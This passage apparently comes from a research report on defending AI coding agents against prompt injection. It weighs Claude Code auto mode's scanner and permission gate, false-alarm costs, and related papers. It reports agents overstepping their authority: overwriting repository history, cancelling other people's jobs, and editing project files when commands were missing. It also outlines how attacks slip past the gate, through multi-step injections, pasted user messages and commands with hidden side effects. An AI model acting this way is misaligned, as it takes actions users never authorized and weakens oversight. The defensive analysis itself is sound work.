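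| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms but lets through another 39 of the 1,000 attempted leaks. The 17 percent is a rough estimate based on 9 of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the repository's history.

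None of these figures measures the scanner. The overeager actions involved no attacker, so there was no planted text for the scanner to spot, and the attempted leaks tested only whether the gate would block an action. Anthropic gives no TPR or FPR for the scanner and no comparison with the scanner switched off. Its claim that the layers compound is plausible, but these data don't test it.

The two stages do suggest a cheap way to link the checks. After an alert, the system could treat the first stage's verdict as final. If alerts affected 2 percent of harmless calls, the overall FPR would be

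0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 8.5% ≈ 0.56%,

compared with 0.4 percent now. For calls after an alert, the share of missed leaks would fall from 5.7 to 1.8 percent. This assumes that calls after an alert resemble those in Anthropic's tests, which may be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't report trying it.

### A stress test of the gate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested how well auto mode handles vague requests. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they might cover and how much was at stake. For each prompt, a fixed policy defined which items the user had authorized. Similar items belonging to other people or projects were located beside them.

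Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. An LLM compared each action with the policy. A person checked 50 of the LLM's judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the gate's LLM judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that ran without judgement | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

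These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues caution against a direct comparison. Their test puts authorized and unauthorized targets as close together as possible, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their tasks are also synthetic, and the results cover one model and the gate as it was in April 2026.

The results show a drawback of hiding tool outputs from the gate. To know that a job belongs to someone else, the gate would have to read the list of jobs, which is a tool output. Anthropic lists an agent guessing which job to cancel as an example of what auto mode blocks, but in the stress test, 17 of the 32 unsafe actions in the job-cancellation tasks went ahead.

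Another gap is that the gate's LLM never checked file edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. This was more likely in the test than in most projects, because the test kept operational records in the project directory and the expected commands weren't always available.

None of the tasks contained an injection, but an injection could exploit the same gap. If injected text persuades the agent to change a project file, only the scanner's warning and the agent's own caution protect against it. Sending file edits to the gate's LLM after a scanner alert would close this gap without adding checks to sessions that have no alert.

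The gate blocked more calls of every kind when a task involved production systems instead of less important ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. An alert meant simply to make the gate stricter might have the same effect if it indicates only that the situation is dangerous, because it wouldn't identify which call was wrong.

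Auto mode raised the overall share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7 to only 32.8 percent. Most of the gain came from blocking restarts of production services.

### Requests that look authorized

Two later papers found limits that arise because the gate relies so heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) compares several agent defences by presenting each with tool calls to allow or refuse. To get auto mode's verdicts, the team put each call in the system prompt as an instruction, so that the agent would propose it. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

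That is mostly what a gate based on the user's authority should do. But an attacker's text also gets the user's authority if it reaches the agent as a user message, for instance because the user pastes in an email or because the host program labels other people's messages as the user's, as happened in the OpenClaw group chats in *LivePI*. Auto mode's scanner might not help, since Anthropic describes it as reading tool outputs. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the gate should refuse even when the user asks for them, including sending code or secrets outside, so the result may not hold for every kind of call.

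*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. Neither effect could be inferred from the user's request or the text of the command.

The paper's alternative runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) and gives the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases the report led the approver to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to finish the task. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. An injection that gets the agent to run a harmful program through an innocent-looking command would pose the same problem. A report of the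 effects would show some of the damage even if the scanner missed the injection.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The August post reports the results of testing auto mode against 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run the test and had not seen the scenarios in advance. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

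| Agent | ASR without the automatic checks | ASR with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0.00% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The figure of zero is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09 percent is the average for the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the scanner and the gate together could have stopped only about two attacks, far too few to show which one mattered or whether linking them would help.

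Codex's Auto-review mode, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, left more room for improvement, cutting successful attacks from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. However, these are Anthropic's figures for a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test. OpenAI's figures for its own guardrail, described earlier, come from synthetic conversations, not a deployed agent under attack. VentureBeat noted in March 2026 that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.2 lacked figures on how well its defences withstand repeated attempts, though the comparison concerned jailbreaks.

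Browser tests of Opus 5 are somewhat more informative about auto mode as a whole. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode's safeguards on. TechFeed, in a second-hand summary, gives an attack success rate of 3.70 percent without them. If that is right, the safeguards stopped attacks that the model alone would have followed. But the scanner and the gate were switched on together, so their separate effects can't be determined from this comparison.

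Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the gate on its own. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the gate more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. In another test, the gate blocked 937 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, or 89 percent.

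Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, pointed out that this still leaves 11 percent. He accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package.

### An attack that worked most of the time

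Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he could get Claude Code to run an attacker's code, starting from an ordinary request to summarize a website. He was attacking Opus 5 in auto mode, the combination for which Anthropic had reported 0.00 percent. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a commentary on his post, says the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five.

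These samples are tiny, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But even 15 percent would be a serious weakness, and would be inconsistent with the belief that auto mode stops nearly every injection.

Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded, and that set didn't include Rehberger's. If someone added his attack as a 73rd scenario and it worked in 7 of 10 attempts, the overall ASR would still be only 7 in 730, or about 1 percent.

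The attacks also had different targets. The 72 scenarios came from attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results, and tested whether those attacks carried over to newer models. Rehberger targeted Opus 5 in auto mode directly. Anthropic's 720 attempts also cover only 72 distinct scenarios, because the ten attempts at each scenario resemble each other. Even with no successes in 72 independent scenarios, an attack could still work in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios.

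According to the commentary, each step of Rehberger's attack looked reasonable by itself. A gate that judges one call at a time without the tool outputs has difficulty detecting such an attack, because the danger may lie in how the calls combine or in the contents of a file.

The attack could succeed only if the gate allowed the call and either the scanner raised no alert or the agent continued despite the alert. Passing the scanner's alerts to the gate would have helped only in the second case, because in the first there was no alert to pass on.

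The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was as designed. Rehberger argues that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

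In a post of 27 August, Willison pointed out that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode kept the agent from stopping the harmful code. A rule that blocks all side-effecting calls after an alert would make this more common, because stopping a malicious program or deleting its files requires a side-effecting call. A developer who adds such a rule should therefore leave the agent a safe way to undo damage, or at least send those calls to the user immediately.

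## What false alarms cost users and agents

Suppose the quarterly report contains the harmless sentence "Please send comments to the finance team by Friday" and no planted instruction. The scanner raises an alert anyway, and the agent then proposes to email the report to Alice. The harm from this false alarm depends on how the system responds.

### One false alarm and four responses

If the system stops the task, Alice gets nothing and the user loses any work the agent has already done. Restarting probably won't help, because a small classifier gives the same text the same score each time. It will flag the report again until someone edits the file, raises the threshold or turns the scanner off.

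If the gate refuses the email but lets the agent continue, the agent has to plan again. Whoever pays for the model pays for the extra calls, and the user waits longer. Planning again helps when there is another acceptable way to finish the task, but here the task is to send the email. The agent may give up, propose the same email again or look for a way around the refusal, such as creating a public link to the report, which would be riskier than the email.

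The system can also remove the flagged sentence from the agent's context and let the agent continue. The file doesn't change, so Alice still gets the complete report. But if the user also wanted a cover note listing any deadlines, the agent would leave out the Friday deadline, and neither the user nor Alice would know anything was missing.

Finally, the system can ask the user, who may need only a few seconds to approve the email. But if the agent is working overnight, the email waits until morning. Unnecessary questions also take up the user's attention, and a user who answers many of them may read the next one less carefully.

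### Experiments on blocking and recovery

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, tested a defence that removes suspicious text and lets the agent continue. After a tool returns its output, AgentSentry reruns the agent's next step with and without the suspicious text, keeping the user's request the same and executing no calls. If the agent proposes the call only when the text is present, and a separate probe also indicates that the text is meant to direct the agent, AgentSentry gives the agent the cleaned text and lets it choose again.

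To measure the value of continuing after an alarm, they built a version that used the same detector but ended the task at every alarm. They ran both versions on 560 attacked office tasks from AgentDojo, with Qwen3-Max as the agent. No attack succeeded against either. The blocking version completed 55.36 percent of the user's tasks, slightly fewer than an agent with no defence, while the full system completed 92.32 percent, a difference of 207 tasks.

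*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal followed by a retry. A separate LLM, which doesn't see the raw tool outputs, checks whether each proposed call uses a tool that suits the assistant's role, serves the user's goal and has arguments that match what the user specified. If a call fails, the LLM sends the agent the rule that the call broke and a restatement of what the agent may do. The agent then writes one new call.

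| Attack | Utility under attack, blocking only | Utility under attack, with a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 0% | 85.56% |
| Indirect injection | 13.33% | 66.67% |

In a direct injection, one message contains the genuine task and the attack. A gate that rejects the whole message also rejects the task, so the 0 percent result is largely due to the setup. The indirect result is closer to the quarterly-report case.

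In a separate comparison, going from one retry to three raised utility under indirect injection only from 73.21 percent to 74.85 percent and nearly doubled the time per task. With a single retry, AgentVisor runs the new call without checking it again. Only 1.73 percent of indirect attacks succeeded in this comparison, but an attacker who knew the second attempt was unchecked might succeed more often.

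### Attacked tasks and harmless tasks

These experiments measure the harm from blocking tasks under attack, which differs from the harm from false alarms. An agent under attack has often proposed the wrong call, so a refusal can send it back to the user's task, whereas a false alarm blocks the right call and sends the agent away from the task. The recovery rates may therefore overstate how often agents recover from false alarms.

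Alarms are also less frequent when there is no attack. With Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry intervened in only 4 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Ending the task at every alarm could therefore have stopped at most about 4 percent of harmless tasks, whereas under attack it reduced task completion by 37 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran other defences on the harmless tasks, and the results show roughly how often an interruption stops a task from being finished. The table combines the results for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, using counts calculated from the published percentages. Without a defence, the three models completed 229 of 291 runs.

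| Defence | Main response to an alarm | Harmless runs interrupted | Fewer runs completed than without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa scanner | Removes tool output | 184 | 101 |
| MELON | Stops the task or the call | 51 | 36 |
| AttriGuard | Rejects the call | 68 | 15 |
| CausalArmor | Cleans the suspicious passages | 164 | 27 |
| AgentSentry | Cleans the text and continues | 11 | 4 |

MELON lost about 7 completed runs for every 10 it interrupted, while CausalArmor lost fewer than 2. Cleaning selected passages, as CausalArmor does, therefore seems to do less damage per false alarm than stopping the run, as MELON does. But CausalArmor interrupted so many runs that it still lost more completed runs than AttriGuard did.

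These ratios are imprecise. Each defence interrupted different tasks, and the agent would have failed some of them anyway. Results also vary between runs, since GPT-3.5-turbo completed three more tasks with AgentSentry than without it.

Recovery can also add time and token use to tasks that never have a false alarm. AgentSentry must run its comparisons to check whether anything is wrong. On harmless tasks, it raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Over 97 tasks, this adds about 34 minutes. AgentVisor added less time, with harmless AgentDojo tasks taking 9.1 seconds instead of 6.5.

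### Denials in Claude Code

When the gate in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without working around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, the system ends the run. Anthropic argues that the agent can therefore recover from false positives, usually with a single retry for each.

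At the gate's published FPR of 0.4 percent, a session with 200 harmless calls that reach the gate would have

200 × 0.004 = 0.8

false denials on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. A gate that ended the session at every denial would therefore ruin more than half of such sessions.

Independent errors would almost never trigger the escalation rule. The chance that the gate wrongly blocks three given calls in a row is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million, and 20 false denials would take around 5,000 harmless calls. But errors can easily repeat. If the gate misreads the user's request and the agent keeps proposing the email to Alice, the third denial may come within a minute. The user can then approve the email, which is a reasonable outcome for a false alarm. But if the agent is under attack, the same rule lets a person approve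 a harmful call that the gate has already blocked three times.

In August, Anthropic reported that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and called this evidence that auto mode was "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10 percent of sessions if the gate checked about 26 harmless calls in each session.

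### What approval rates show about attention

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97 percent. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because most of the calls are probably safe. If 10 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous calls, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of the prompts, compared with 100 percent for someone who approves everything without reading. The useful measure is how many of the 10 dangerous calls the reviewer refuses.

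Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that they treat the two differently, but a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a natural way to ask for changes. Users also avoid permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62 percent had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Fatigue could explain this, but users may also trust the agent or run it on a safely isolated machine.

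An experiment that Anthropic published on 7 August provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the gate refused 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

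The testers also added very little to the gate. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed. If both the gate and a tester had checked every command, the share they caught would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers weren't protecting their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Developers might be more careful with a production database, but an attacker's command may be less obviously dangerous than those in the study. The drop after 50 prompts could partly reflect who reached that point, if people who clicked quickly saw more prompts. Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

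Anthropic's data from real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Habituation and alert fatigue

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, an effect called habituation. It also cites studies that found people paid limited attention to Android permissions and had a limited understanding of them.

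This tendency probably carries over to agent approvals, though the effect may be larger or smaller. A browser tends to show the same warning each time, about a page the user has chosen to visit. An agent's approval prompts show commands that vary, which may hold the user's attention better, but the agent chose those commands and the user may not understand why it needs them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

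Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, but they did not measure code quality directly. The agents may have improved, which would make it sensible for reviewers to approve more and comment less. Code review also differs from a permission prompt because reviewers can take hours and read the finished work, while an agent's user decides on a single command before it runs.

Alert fatigue among security analysts is a looser comparison. Analysts who monitor a network can face Axelsson's base-rate problem, in which nearly all alerts are false. An agent's users would face it too if the system asked them about every scanner alert. But analysts are specialists whose main job is to investigate alerts, often after the event, whereas an agent's user is trying to do something else and the agent can't continue until they answer. Success in training analysts to handle alerts may therefore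 be weak evidence of what ordinary users would do.

Users who manually approve fewer tool calls aren't necessarily overseeing the agent less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking individual calls and started watching the work as a whole.

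### Asking less often

A system can interrupt users less by asking only about calls that could do real damage. After an alert on the quarterly report, it would let the agent read another file without asking the user, but might ask before the agent sends an email. The cost-based threshold described earlier is one way to decide which calls qualify. LivePI's gate, which worked roughly like this, interrupted 1.00 percent of calls on harmless tasks.

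Claude Code prompts the user to approve some actions even in its most permissive mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these actions, which include deleting critical directories and using tools for which the user has set an explicit "ask" rule. Another mode, for unattended scripts, denies any call that would otherwise cause a prompt. This avoids a delay but also blocks calls the user might have approved.

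Asking users for permission less often doesn't ensure that they look more closely at the remaining requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The study included no prompt injections.

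| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so people in that group had the same chance to block them, with fewer distractions. They blocked slightly fewer, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue.

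Setting rules in advance did worse. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Some approvals may have reflected what they wanted. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. But a developer can't assume that a rule requiring approval will stop unrequested actions.

### Showing the evidence

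An approval prompt that shows only a command may not give the user enough information to refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code the script contains.

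Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. This distinction matters for retries, because a simple "no" to a public link may leave it unclear whether the agent should email the file instead or stop trying to share it.

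A gate that receives scanner alerts could use its approval prompt to explain how the alert relates to the call. If the agent proposed one email to Alice and a second address, the prompt might read: "You named Alice. The other address appears only in a report that the scanner flagged." This would help the user approve one recipient and refuse the other. The prompt could also quote the flagged sentence, but it should identify the source, because a line about what "our auditor" needs could persuade the user as easily as the agent.

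None of these studies tests a prompt that includes a scanner's evidence. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, yet people who saw all 18 prompts still approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Better information probably helps, but it can't replace a gate that blocks calls automatically.

### Rechecking before interrupting

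A second check can remove many false alarms before they affect users or agents. In a session of 200 harmless gated calls, the first stage of auto mode's gate alone would wrongly deny about 17, and adding the second stage reduces this to 0.8.

AgentSentry provides similar evidence for text. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues cleaned the text whenever the probe found something that seemed to direct the agent, and so intervened in 21 of 36 harmless tasks. When AgentSentry first checked whether the text had influenced the proposed call, it intervened in 6 of the 36 and stopped about as many attacks as the first method. In the quarterly-report task, such a check should clear the sentence about comments, because the agent would propose emailing Alice with or without that sentence.

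Rechecking can weaken security because the second check can clear a real attack, as auto mode's second stage sometimes did in Anthropic's tests. A developer could therefore skip the recheck for the few calls where a missed attack would be very expensive, such as a large payment, and accept more false alarms on those calls.
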